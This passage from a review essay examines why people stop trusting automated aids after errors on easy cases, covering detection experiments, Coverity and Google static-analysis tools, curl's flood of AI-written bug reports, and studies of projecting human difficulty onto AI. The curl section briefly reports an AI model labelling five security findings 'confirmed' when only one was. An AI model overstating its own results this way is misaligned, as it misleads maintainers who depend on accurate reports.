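The result is odd in practical terms, because an aid's errors on easy targets do the least harm. Suppose a person judges 100 pictures, half of them easy and half difficult, and working alone gets all the easy ones right and 15 of the difficult ones wrong. With an aid that makes 10 errors, all on easy pictures, the person can judge the easy pictures unaided, follow the aid on the rest and make no errors. If the aid's 10 errors were all on difficult pictures instead, following it on those pictures would leave 10 errors. The first aid is more useful to this person, yet the experiments suggest that people will trust it less, and a person who stops using it will make 15 errors instead of none.

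The example assumes that the person knows where each aid fails. Participants in the first study had reason to think that an aid that missed easy targets would miss difficult ones too, since a detector that overlooks obvious targets usually overlooks hidden ones. An aid that handles every difficult target and fails only on easy ones is rare outside the laboratory. The second study is more realistic in this respect, because its aid that failed on easy trials also failed on difficult ones. It found the same pattern, but participants' distrust on difficult trials was partly justified because the aid did make errors there.

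Misses and false alarms had similar effects in the second study, whereas Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms did more harm. The two results are compatible because the students in Dixon and colleagues' study could easily overlook a miss on the hard-to-read gauge. When a target is in plain view, a miss is about as obvious as a false alarm.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a later experiment, found that errors on easy tasks did not reduce reliance more than errors on hard tasks. Whether this contradicts the earlier result depends partly on why easy errors reduced trust in that experiment, and researchers have suggested at least three reasons.

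### Expecting a nearly perfect aid

People may distrust an aid after an error because they expected it to make almost none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. It suggests that this may come from a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation of flawless performance that any error contradicts. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to the errors of automated agents, describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure a person sees strongly affects how they deal with the system afterwards.

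The students' guess of 14 errors in 200 slides supports a weaker version of this idea, that they expected a very good aid but not a perfect one. Telling them that it was imperfect had apparently not lowered their expectations much.

High expectations alone explain why errors reduce trust, but not why errors on easy targets reduce it more. If an operator expects no errors, missing a soldier in deep shade contradicts that expectation as much as missing one in the open. The explanation works only if people expect different performance on easy and difficult targets. Someone who predicts 14 errors probably expects them on the difficult slides and is surprised by even one on an easy slide. The students gave only a total, so their guesses can't confirm this.

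### Comparing the aid with oneself

In the framework in their 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people estimate the aid's reliability and their own, and use the aid when its reliability looks higher. People tend to overestimate the reliability of an aid they have not used, as well as their own. When the aid makes an error on an easy case, it affects the comparison directly, because the operator knows they would have done better.

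John Lee and Neville Moray found some of the evidence for such a comparison in the early 1990s, using a simulated orange juice plant. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each of three subsystems by hand or leave it automated, though parts of the automation sometimes failed. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. According to *Understanding Is Key*, when faults made the plant too difficult to run by hand, participants turned to the automation even though it was not very reliable.

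Participants' trust dropped sharply after a fault, but they rarely switched a subsystem between automatic and manual control within a session. Many may simply have preferred one way of working.

The plant results also raise a problem for this explanation of easy errors. If people compare the aid with themselves case by case, an easy error should make them work alone on easy cases but still accept help on difficult ones, just as the plant operators accepted help when they could not cope. Madhavan and colleagues instead found that distrust spread to the difficult trials. The comparison can explain this only if people take an easy error as a sign that the aid has low ability in general, and later experiments examined directly whether they do.

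Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, provide a closer test because they recorded what each person would have answered without the aid. Their 75 participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures, chose from memory the one they had seen before and rated their confidence. They then saw which picture the aid recommended and made a final choice. The screen showed whether that choice was correct, and they marked their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

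| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than correct ones raised it. On these averages, it takes about three correct recommendations to offset one wrong one, so trust in an aid that is right about three quarters of the time would stay roughly level.

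Yang and colleagues compared the first two rows to test whether people lose more trust in an aid when it fails on a case they had got right themselves. In both rows, the aid and the final answer were wrong. Trust fell by 5.0 points if the person had been right before seeing the recommendation and by 4.2 if not. The difference was in the predicted direction but small, with an effect size (the average difference divided by its spread) of 0.24, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (*p* = 0.07).

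Even that modest result may not reflect errors on easy cases. The people in the first row had the right answer and gave it up for a wrong one, which is annoying for reasons that have little to do with the aid's ability. An error on an easy case more often looks like the third row, where the person is right, sees a wrong recommendation and keeps the right answer. Trust fell by only 3.7 points there, less than when the person had been wrong all along. Yang and colleagues did not test the difference between those two falls, and it may be chance, but it does not support the idea that people lose more trust over an aid's errors when they outperform it.

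The data show that people lose less trust after errors that cause no harm. Among people whose first answer was right, trust fell significantly less if they kept that answer than if they switched, with an effect size of 0.36. Operators may therefore lose less trust in a detector after an obvious error they see through than after a subtle one that misleads them.

People's comparison of the aid with themselves had a clearer effect on trust when the aid was right. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if the person had first chosen wrongly, and by only 1.2 if they had already chosen correctly, a significant difference with an effect size of 0.53. This suggests another disadvantage for a detector on easy cases, where even correct answers may earn it less trust because the operator didn't need them.

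The experiment is a limited test of how people react when an aid fails on easy trials. People could get the first answer right without finding the trial easy, because a guess between two pictures is right half the time. If someone remembered half the pictures and guessed the rest, a third of their right first answers would be lucky guesses. The researchers also sorted trials by each person's answers instead of making some trials easy on purpose, and they measured trust, not how often people followed the aid.

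### Noticing the errors

The third explanation is that people notice more of the aid's errors on easy tasks, even if they judge each error the same way. *Learning From the Slips of Others* argues that when operators can easily do a task themselves, that ease makes the aid's errors stand out.

Suppose an aid makes 10 errors in 100 cases. If all 10 are on easy cases, the operator notices every one and concludes that the aid is right 90% of the time. If all 10 are on difficult cases, the operator might notice only three and conclude that the aid is right 97% of the time. An operator who gives every noticed error the same weight will therefore trust the aid more when its errors are on difficult cases, even though its accuracy is the same.

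The example leaves out the operator's own mistakes. On a difficult case where the aid is right, an operator who misreads the evidence may believe the aid is wrong. If that happened five times in the 90 cases the second aid got right, the operator would count eight errors, nearly as many as with the first aid. The aid that fails on difficult cases therefore benefits from its errors being harder to see only if operators know when they are unsure and give it the benefit of the doubt.

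*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of making a task harder. People may rely on an aid more because they find the task difficult, even when they would do better alone. But the aid may also make more errors, and if people can see those errors, they may use it less.

This explanation can be tested against the other two by letting operators learn the truth about every case. If easy errors do more harm only because people notice them, feedback that also reveals the difficult errors should remove the difference, whereas it should remain if people regard an easy error as worse in itself. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, feedback on each final answer let participants work out whether the aid had been right, so its errors were equally visible whether or not the participant had known the answer. The extra penalty for failing where the participant had succeeded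 was small and uncertain, as expected if visibility accounted for much of the difference.

Outside the laboratory, few operators get feedback like that. A screener who passes a bag on the aid's advice seldom learns what was in it. Screeners therefore judge the aid by its obvious misses, because they rarely find out about the difficult ones.

### Telling people why the aid errs

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If operators expect too much of the aid, they need a realistic account of it before they use it. If they misjudge how well it performs compared with them, they need to see both its record and their own. If they notice only its errors on easy targets, they need to learn about the rest.

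The 2003 studies tested the first of these. Knowing why the aid might err increased both trust and use. For example, operators using a routine that searches for contrasts might be told that a patch of shade can look like a person. They can then attribute a seemingly stupid error to shade rather than conclude that the aid is useless.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why the aid might err increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. Such an explanation makes errors easier to excuse but doesn't help the operator predict how many there will be. A supplier could use it to restore trust in a good detector or to make a bad one seem trustworthy.

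Showing operators a record of performance should be safer, because it encourages reliance only on an aid that performs well. In a follow-up to the soldier experiments that the 2001 report describes, feedback on the aid's superior performance reduced disuse, whether it came after each slide, at the end or both. But the 81% who preferred their own decisions after learning the totals show that feedback does not eliminate disuse. Totals also omit the most important information, which is whether the errors fell on easy or difficult pictures. In the example with two aids, both would have the same record of 10 errors in 100, and the operator would still not know to follow one of them on every difficult picture.

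Madhavan and colleagues made the more specific recommendation of telling operators about the aid's functional limitations so that they can judge where it is more accurate than they are. This would suit an aid with a known weakness. A screener who knew that a scanner often missed large objects lying flat could watch for those and keep trusting it with the rest.

Information about individual cases does not guarantee that people will use an aid well either. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid that stated how certain it was of each judgement. Its sensitivity was 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time if it had no bias towards either answer. People working with it still did little better than they would have under the least efficient strategies McCarley modelled for combining two opinions, and they used its judgements much less effectively than pairs of people used each other's.

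## Programmers who drop bug-finding tools after obvious mistakes

A static analysis tool reads source code without running it and reports places that look like bugs. One common rule is that code that locks a piece of data must later unlock it. The tool follows the possible paths through the code and reports any path that ends with the data still locked. A programmer then has to judge whether the report is right. Sonar, a company that sells such a tool, explains that the analysis uses only the code, not the inputs the software will receive in use. It can therefore report a problem on a path that the software never takes.

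Programmers can usually check a bug-finding tool's report at their desks, and ignoring one seldom causes immediate harm. They can also often stop using the tool without asking anyone. Companies that make or run these tools have described why programmers stop using them, and the tool's obvious mistakes are prominent in one of those accounts.

### What Coverity learned from its customers

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe how they turned a university research project into Coverity, a commercial bug finder with about 700 customers by the end of 2009. In their experience, once more than 30% of reports are false, people easily start to ignore the tool, and true bugs get lost among the false ones. Coverity aimed to keep false reports below 20% in its established checks, and typically chose giving fewer false reports over finding more bugs.

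These percentages are shares of reports, so 30% false means a predictive value of 70%. People in the chemical plant experiments acted on nearly all alarms at that level. But they could respond with one click, whereas a programmer has to understand the code and then repair it. Programmers may also think the bug isn't worth fixing. When Coverity's staff showed customers serious memory errors, some replied that the software would crash and somebody would call.

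The order of the reports also mattered. Bessey and colleagues found that people tended to dismiss the tool if roughly the first three reports were false. This can be reasonable. Suppose a new user thinks a tool is equally likely to be good, with 20% of its reports false, or bad, with 80% false. The probability that the first three reports are all false is 0.8% for the good tool and 51% for the bad one, so a user who sees this should be about 98% sure that the tool is bad. The calculation assumes that the reports are independent, but often they aren't, because one unusual coding habit that the tool misreads can produce a run of false reports. A user who gives up at that point never sees the later reports that might have corrected the impression.

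Coverity's sales trials made this worse. An engineer ran the tool on code it had never processed and presented the results within hours, with no time to pick out the best ones.

Bessey and colleagues single out "stupid" false reports as especially harmful because customers concluded from them that the tool itself was stupid. Madhavan and colleagues found the same spread of distrust from easy cases to hard ones in the laboratory. Bessey and colleagues add a social reason that the laboratory studies lack. An expensive tool needs a champion inside the company, and the champion usually has at least one enemy there. That enemy can use a silly false report to mock the tool, and even colleagues who could never follow a dispute about a subtle bug can understand the joke.

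Programmers who distrust the tool then label complicated bugs as false, which makes the tool look worse and the next dismissal easier. Bessey and colleagues saw this happen even when the reports were true. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C language allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, and after a heated argument the two sides agreed to disagree. Coverity's software also saved such labels and reapplied them each time it checked the code. Programmers therefore didn't have to judge the same false report every night, but any true bug they had labeled false also kept that label in later checks.

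Missed bugs damaged the tool's reputation much less, since customers rarely knew about them. The exceptions were bugs the customer already knew about, such as one planted as a test, one that had caused trouble the week before, or one an earlier version of the tool had found. This fits Dixon and colleagues' suggestion that people notice false alarms more than misses.

This evidence comes from a vendor's experience, not a controlled study. Bessey and colleagues don't report how many customers gave up at each level of false reports, and they acknowledge the problem of drawing lessons from a single product. Nobody compared two tools with equally many false reports, one making silly mistakes and the other subtle ones. Their account makes the effect of easy errors plausible outside the laboratory, but it doesn't measure that effect.

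### Google's limit on unwanted reports

Google had tried several bug finders, including Coverity's, but its programmers had largely stopped using them. In *Tricorder*, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) blame false reports, trouble handling the amount of code, and a poor fit with how people worked. In 2014, only 35 of Google's developers ran the tool FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of those ran it just once.

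During one week in May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). Many of the warnings pointed to real bugs that were not important enough to fix.

Google therefore began to count a report as an "effective false positive" whenever a developer chose not to act on it. This includes reports of real bugs that the developer didn't understand, but not mistaken reports that lead the developer to write clearer code. The measure thus combines false alarms, nuisance alarms, and true alarms that people misread.

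Tricorder, the system described by Sadowski and colleagues, posts reports as comments on a proposed code change while a colleague reviews it. Google requires effective false positives to stay below 10% of these reports. It allows none from checks built into the compiler, the program that turns source code into software, because those reports stop work until someone fixes the problem. The 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, but it later seemed to suit developers.

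Each comment has a "Not useful" button. Reviewers can also click "Please fix", and the author of the change can often click to apply a suggested fix. Sadowski and colleagues calculate

not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix).

In 2015 Google put a check on probation at a rate of 10%, and might turn it off at once if the rate passed 25%. By 2018 the team was disabling any check above 10% until its author improved it, but rarely had to remove one permanently.

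By January 2018 developers were clicking "Not useful" about 250 times a day, compared with more than 5,000 clicks on "Please fix" and about 3,000 applied fixes, for a not-useful rate of about 3%. This low rate does not prove that developers ignored few reports. In the earlier figures, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, and reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. The review page did not display most of the others because they concerned lines that the programmer had not changed, and Google could not measure how many people had looked at the rest. A comment that a developer silently ignores is an effective false positive, but the rate does not count it. The rate also leaves out many successes, because developers often fix a problem before anyone clicks.

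Removing individual checks addresses the problem Coverity had, where a few bad reports made programmers distrust all the others. Google's developers asked for more checks as they came to trust the system, which suggests that the policy worked. But Google had also moved the reports into code review and added suggested fixes, so the limit on false reports may explain only part of that trust.

### What developers said in interviews

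In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers. Sixteen were from one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but they had many complaints.

| Subject of complaint | Developers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Results that were hard to understand | 19 |
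| Settings that were hard to adjust | 17 |
| Poor fit with the way they worked | 15 |
| Output, including false reports and long lists | 14 |
| Weak support for working in teams | 9 |

Some developers said they would mind false reports and long lists less if the tools presented them better. One described scrolling through a long list of FindBugs warnings that gave no context as sifting through junk, and no longer wanted to bother with the tool. Others disliked having to leave their development environment to read the results.

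The interviews support Coverity's observation that people need to understand a report before they will believe it. They give less support to the claim that false reports are the main reason programmers don't use the tools. However, the counts show how many people raised a problem, not how many gave up a tool because of it. Johnson and colleagues interviewed only people who had used such tools, some of whom had also built one.

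### Real bugs that programmers never hear about

A company can keep false reports down by withholding reports that people are likely to misunderstand, but some of those describe real bugs. For many years Coverity gave up checking for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Bessey and colleagues say that these errors were not too difficult to find but were harder to explain to many users.

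Removing a check that produces many false reports helps most when programmers would otherwise ignore the whole tool. Suppose a tool gives 100 reports, 35 of them false. Simple checks produce 60 of the reports, including nine false ones, and a check for complicated bugs produces the other 40, including 26 false ones. Removing the complicated check lowers the false share from 35% to 15%. If programmers would otherwise have ignored the tool, they now find 51 real bugs instead of none. If they would have read every report anyway, they miss 14 of the 65 real bugs but save the time spent on 26 false reports.

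Under Google's measure, a true report that nobody understands counts against a check just as a false one does. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, by researchers at Amazon, similarly notes that developers may often ignore a rule either because it raises many false alarms or because its advice is impossible to act on. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, by Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, also considers whether engineers act on reports, but recommends balancing the reports engineers ignore against the bugs the analysis misses.

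A better explanation can sometimes keep a check in use. About once a week, someone at Google complained that a check on a text-formatting function was wrong. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the programmers were using others. After the team explained this in the warning message, the complaints stopped.

### Wrong AI-written reports at curl

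Since 2025, AI models have produced bug reports that look much more like a human expert's work, including many that were completely wrong. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development.

From April 2019, curl paid a bounty to outsiders who found security flaws. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards (Stenberg, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). But in May 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help, and that the project would now instantly ban anyone who submitted what it judged to be "AI slop" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

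Some of these reports cited functions that did not exist or warned about ordinary features of the C language, according to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Many were long and elaborate, and volunteers and staff spent a lot of time disproving them. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg also required people to declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People banned by curl could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026 curl received seven submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and it ended the bounty at the end of the month.

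The curl project was not rejecting AI bug finders as such, although a ban after one absurd report resembles the reaction that Coverity feared. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The developers were also scanning the code with several AI tools themselves, which led to 200 to 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. They abolished a payment that encouraged people to submit reports without checking them. Having to disprove so many wrong reports gave them reason to do this even if no error had affected their trust in AI.

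### When most AI reports became accurate

The flood of junk reports had ended by April 2026, when Stenberg published *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The project was again confirming about 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, and nearly all showed signs of AI help. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg answered that the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved. Occasional bad reports still arrived. In August, curl banned a researcher who had sent one after apparently being misled by an AI, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 August 2026.

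With a confirmation rate of 15%, about 85% of reports did not reveal a vulnerability, far above the 30% that Coverity considered dangerous. Yet Stenberg called the quality of the reports high. Many of the unconfirmed reports described real bugs that had no serious effect on security. Two scans by Anthropic's AI show how much the share of false alarms depends on what counts as false.

| | Mythos model, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
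|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs at all | 3 | 4 |

Mythos labelled all five of its security findings "confirmed", but Stenberg and colleagues needed several hours to establish that only one was a vulnerability. The model also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. OSS Scanner is an Anthropic service that scans important free software. Four of its 45 reports on curl (9%) were wrong even as bug reports, which would be just within Google's limit if the developers acted on all the others. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that one of the four had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it warned about. As claims about security, 89% of the reports were wrong, though curl had recently become stricter about what it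 counts as a vulnerability.

After a year of absurd reports, curl's developers still investigated the good ones, and they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, according to Stenberg. Coverity's experience would suggest that they should have learned to dismiss good reports too. But unlike many of Coverity's customers, they know the code thoroughly and usually find out whether a report is true. They also have more to lose if they miss a vulnerability. By the rule used for the chemical plant, investigating every report is worthwhile at a 15% confirmation rate if missing a vulnerability is more than about six times as bad as a needless investigation, which is surely the case for software with billions of installations.

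Even accurate reports have strained the curl project. In May 2026 it was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg said he was working even longer hours than usual. Since late October, the project has told people to submit less serious vulnerabilities in public so that others can help assess them. Stenberg has rejected calls to ignore all AI reports, because that would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed.

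Stenberg has, however, suggested reconsidering whether curl should take part in OSS Scanner if its findings remain so trivial. Whether leaving would be disuse depends on what else the scanner would find. Before curl enrolled, a researcher at Anthropic had used the scanner to find one of the project's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, a flaw that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. But Stenberg thinks other people with capable AI models would probably have found and reported the 45 problems anyway. If that holds for serious flaws too, curl could leave the programme without losing much protection.

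## Experiments on what people infer when AI fails at something easy

Some of Coverity's customers saw a silly report and concluded that the whole tool was stupid, although a tool that misreads a simple line of code may still be good at finding complicated bugs. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain this inference as a habit people bring from judging one another. A child who cannot add 7 and 5 probably cannot do fractions either, and people reason the same way about AI, although its errors may follow a different pattern.

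The two economists tested this on AI systems that answer mathematics and parenting questions, not on detectors. They studied what people conclude about an AI's other answers after seeing it get one wrong, which also matters for detectors.

### Judging an AI like a pupil

The theory assumes that people credit an agent, human or AI, with a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics. They expect more capable agents to do better at every task, and all agents to do worse at harder tasks. Examiners assume much the same when they estimate a pupil's ability from a few dozen answers.

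It also assumes that failures on easy tasks separate weak agents from strong ones better than failures on hard tasks do. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent fails an easy task 2% of the time and a weak one 20%. On a hard task, they fail 40% and 70% of the time. With even odds at the start, the chance that an agent is strong after one failure is

strong agent's failure rate / (strong agent's failure rate + weak agent's failure rate).

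That gives 2 / (2 + 20), or 9%, after an easy failure and 40 / (40 + 70), or 36%, after a hard one. The same method works for successes, and the results can be used to estimate how well the agent will do on the next hard task.

| What the person has seen | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected success on the next hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 33% |
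| Failure on a hard task | 36% | 41% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 47% |
| Success on a hard task | 67% | 50% |

So an easy failure lowers expectations for hard tasks more than a hard failure does. (The paper's formal condition on failure rates has its inequality the wrong way round, but its explanation and predictions match the version given here.)

For this reasoning to work on an AI, a person has to know which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people partly substitute what is hard for humans, which they call human projection:

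perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI.

The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a person judges the AI entirely by what humans find hard.

Projection misleads people when an AI's success does not depend on how hard humans find the task. Suppose a strong AI fails 10% of tasks and a weak one 40%, at every level of human difficulty. After any failure, the chance that the AI is strong is then 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. Someone who applied the human failure rates above would estimate that chance at 9% after a failure on an easy task, which is too harsh, and at 36% after a failure on a hard one, which is too lenient.

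### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They gave the questions to adults online and defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. The average difficulty was 30%.

In August 2023, the researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. It got just over 82% right, and did about as well on questions people found hard as on those they found easy. Models have improved enormously since then, so that score is out of date. But GPT-3.5 suited the experiment because how hard people found a question barely predicted whether the model would get it wrong.

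One group of 222 people then predicted how a randomly chosen person had done, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried to solve 10 questions and estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had got each one right, with small bonuses for accuracy. The researchers never mentioned AI to the first group or human test-takers to the second.

| | Predicted success of a random person | Predicted success of ChatGPT |
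|---|---|---|
| Easiest questions | about 85% | about 90% |
| Hardest questions | about 30% | about 65% |
| Average | 64% | 80% |

People's average prediction of ChatGPT's performance was close to its actual average, but they expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Their predictions accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results across questions, compared with 39% when they predicted how other people would do.

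As questions got harder, participants' predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their predictions for people. Participants may have made some allowance for AI being different, but much of the gap may come from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people made predictions for them that fell almost as gently. The procedure may also have encouraged participants to project their own difficulty onto ChatGPT, since they judged its chances on each question just after struggling with it themselves.

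### One failure or success

The next part of the experiment tested how people react to a single result. Participants first predicted whether the person or ChatGPT had solved a hard question. They then saw an answer to a different question, marked right or wrong, and could revise their prediction. Either nearly everyone could solve this second question or most people got it wrong. The analysis covered 231 people judging humans and 809 judging ChatGPT.

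People lowered their predictions more after an easy failure than after a hard one. The study's estimates imply an extra drop of about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 for a human. Hard successes had a larger effect, raising predictions for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than easy successes did.

The researchers marked every answer as right or wrong, and the easy failure still reduced trust more. The effect therefore can't be explained only by people noticing easy errors more. But the difference was a modest 5 points, so noticing could still matter a great deal where nobody marks the answers.

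The true effect of an easy failure might be larger than measured. People always made predictions about a hard question, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise directly from one question to similar ones. A hard failure would then count for more because it resembled the question being predicted, which would narrow the gap between hard and easy failures. The comparison of failures with successes also has a flaw, because people who saw ChatGPT fail were more likely to get a comprehension check wrong. The researchers dropped and replaced those who got it wrong, so the people who remained may have differed from those who saw ChatGPT succeed.

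### Carrying beliefs from one kind of task to another

That experiment used only math questions, but *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a similar habit across different abilities. People expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, and still did after seeing evidence against it.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next, even though its accuracy differed between tasks and they had good reason to set aside what the last one had shown. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 or 4 points higher.

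Biswas and colleagues also found that, within a task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, which the calculation above uses, would require. People who update this cautiously will rarely go from even odds to 9% after one mistake, so a single failure on an easy case may lower an operator's opinion of a detector without leading them to stop using it.

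### Giving an AI all of the work or none

People's beliefs about an AI matter most when they decide which tasks to give it. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a manager who can assign easy and hard tasks to people or to an AI. The manager knows how well people perform and judges how difficult a task is for the AI entirely by how difficult it is for people. Suppose the manager tries the AI only on hard tasks. If it does better than people on them, the manager concludes that it is more capable overall and gives it the easy tasks too. If it does worse, the manager gives all the tasks to people. The manager therefore never keeps the work divided between people and the AI, even when that would give the best results.

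A manager with a low opinion of the AI can go on giving it no tasks indefinitely, however good it is, because the manager then sees no results that could correct that opinion. A programmer who abandons a bug finder after its first three reports is in the same position.

In an experiment based on this model, participants made 60 decisions about whether a person or an AI should solve a mathematics problem, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who got 78% of them right, and half were hard for people, who got 23% right. The AI got 66% right on both kinds. Participants then chose who would solve 10 more problems of each kind, for a larger bonus.

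| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Participants who rejected the AI entirely would get 4.3 fewer answers right than if they made the best choice, while those who used it for everything would get only 1.2 fewer. Disuse was therefore the worse mistake, but Dreyfuss and Raux designed the experiment mainly to study overuse.

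### A humanlike presentation

The researchers expected people to project more when an AI seemed more human. They introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and descriptions of what Morgan did. They described it to the others as a "black box" and avoided any suggestion of a person. In the final choice, 34% of the 59 people in the Morgan group used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group.

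Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that presenting an AI as humanlike makes people more likely to assume it has a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. People who thought Morgan, the humanlike AI, was good at easy problems also tended to think it was good at hard ones. This link was weaker for the AI presented as a black box, and it had almost disappeared by the end.

But the neutral presentation also made people think less of the AI. After the 60 decisions, the Morgan group estimated that the AI got 71% of easy problems right, and the black-box group estimated 61%. The true figure was 66%. The Morgan group thought people did about as well as the AI on easy problems, at 72%, while the black-box group thought people did clearly better than the AI, at 69%. That alone could explain why fewer people in the black-box group gave the easy problems to the AI. The effect remained when the researchers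 adjusted for participants' opinions before the 60 decisions, but that adjustment doesn't account for opinions they formed while making the decisions.

In an earlier sample of 309 people, the neutral presentation also led fewer people to use the black box for everything, but it did not lead more of them to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so in the later sample they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level. The evidence that a neutral presentation improves decisions therefore comes mainly from the 117 people in the later sample.

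Experience seems to have corrected much of the projection in both groups. Before the 60 decisions, the Morgan group expected the AI to do 10 points better on easy problems than on hard ones. Afterwards, they estimated 71% for easy problems and 70% for hard ones. The black-box group went from expecting the AI to do 12 points better on easy problems to expecting it to do slightly better on hard ones. Participants also gave the AI more hard problems than easy ones during the task, so most were not behaving like the all-or-nothing manager. However, they learned the result of every decision, which few operators do.

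### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used a real product and recorded whether people went on to use it. ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster, has a chatbot called Dewey that matches each question to an answer vetted by staff. When it picks the wrong match, the user gets a sound answer to a different question.

Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations in which both answers were useless but one misunderstanding seemed more reasonable than the other. In one pair, two users asked which car seat was best. One got advice about where in the car to install a seat, and the other got advice about brands of baby food. Parents recruited to rate the answers found both useless, but their median estimate of the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way was 13% for the first answer and 0.5% for the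 second.

They then recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Everyone saw three useful answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for about half the participants and unreasonable ones for the rest. After each answer, participants estimated how often the chatbot answered parenting questions correctly and rated their trust in it.

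Unreasonable errors reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and reduced trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a large collection of parenting articles. Among those who did not already know the website, 39% chose the chatbot after unreasonable errors and 49% after reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 0.9% of them (about 4 people) used it after unreasonable errors and 3.4% (about 15) after reasonable ones.

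This result is the closest the paper comes to showing disuse outside the laboratory, but projection is not the only possible explanation. Unlike in the mathematics experiment, the researchers did not tell participants which answers were wrong, so part of the difference may come from people noticing one error and not the other. Someone skimming a reply about installing car seats might think it was useful, but nobody would think that of a reply about baby food.

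The paired answers were not perfectly matched for usefulness either. In all five pairs, raters scored the less reasonable answer slightly lower on average. None of these differences was significant by itself, and the researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain such large effects.

It is also unclear whether the harsher judgement was mistaken. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the two kinds of error are equally uninformative because Dewey does not measure similarity as humans do. But they did not compare chatbots to see whether those that confuse car seats with baby food also make more errors overall. People also lost little by turning the chatbot down, since they got more than 500 good articles instead.

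### When an easy failure should reduce trust

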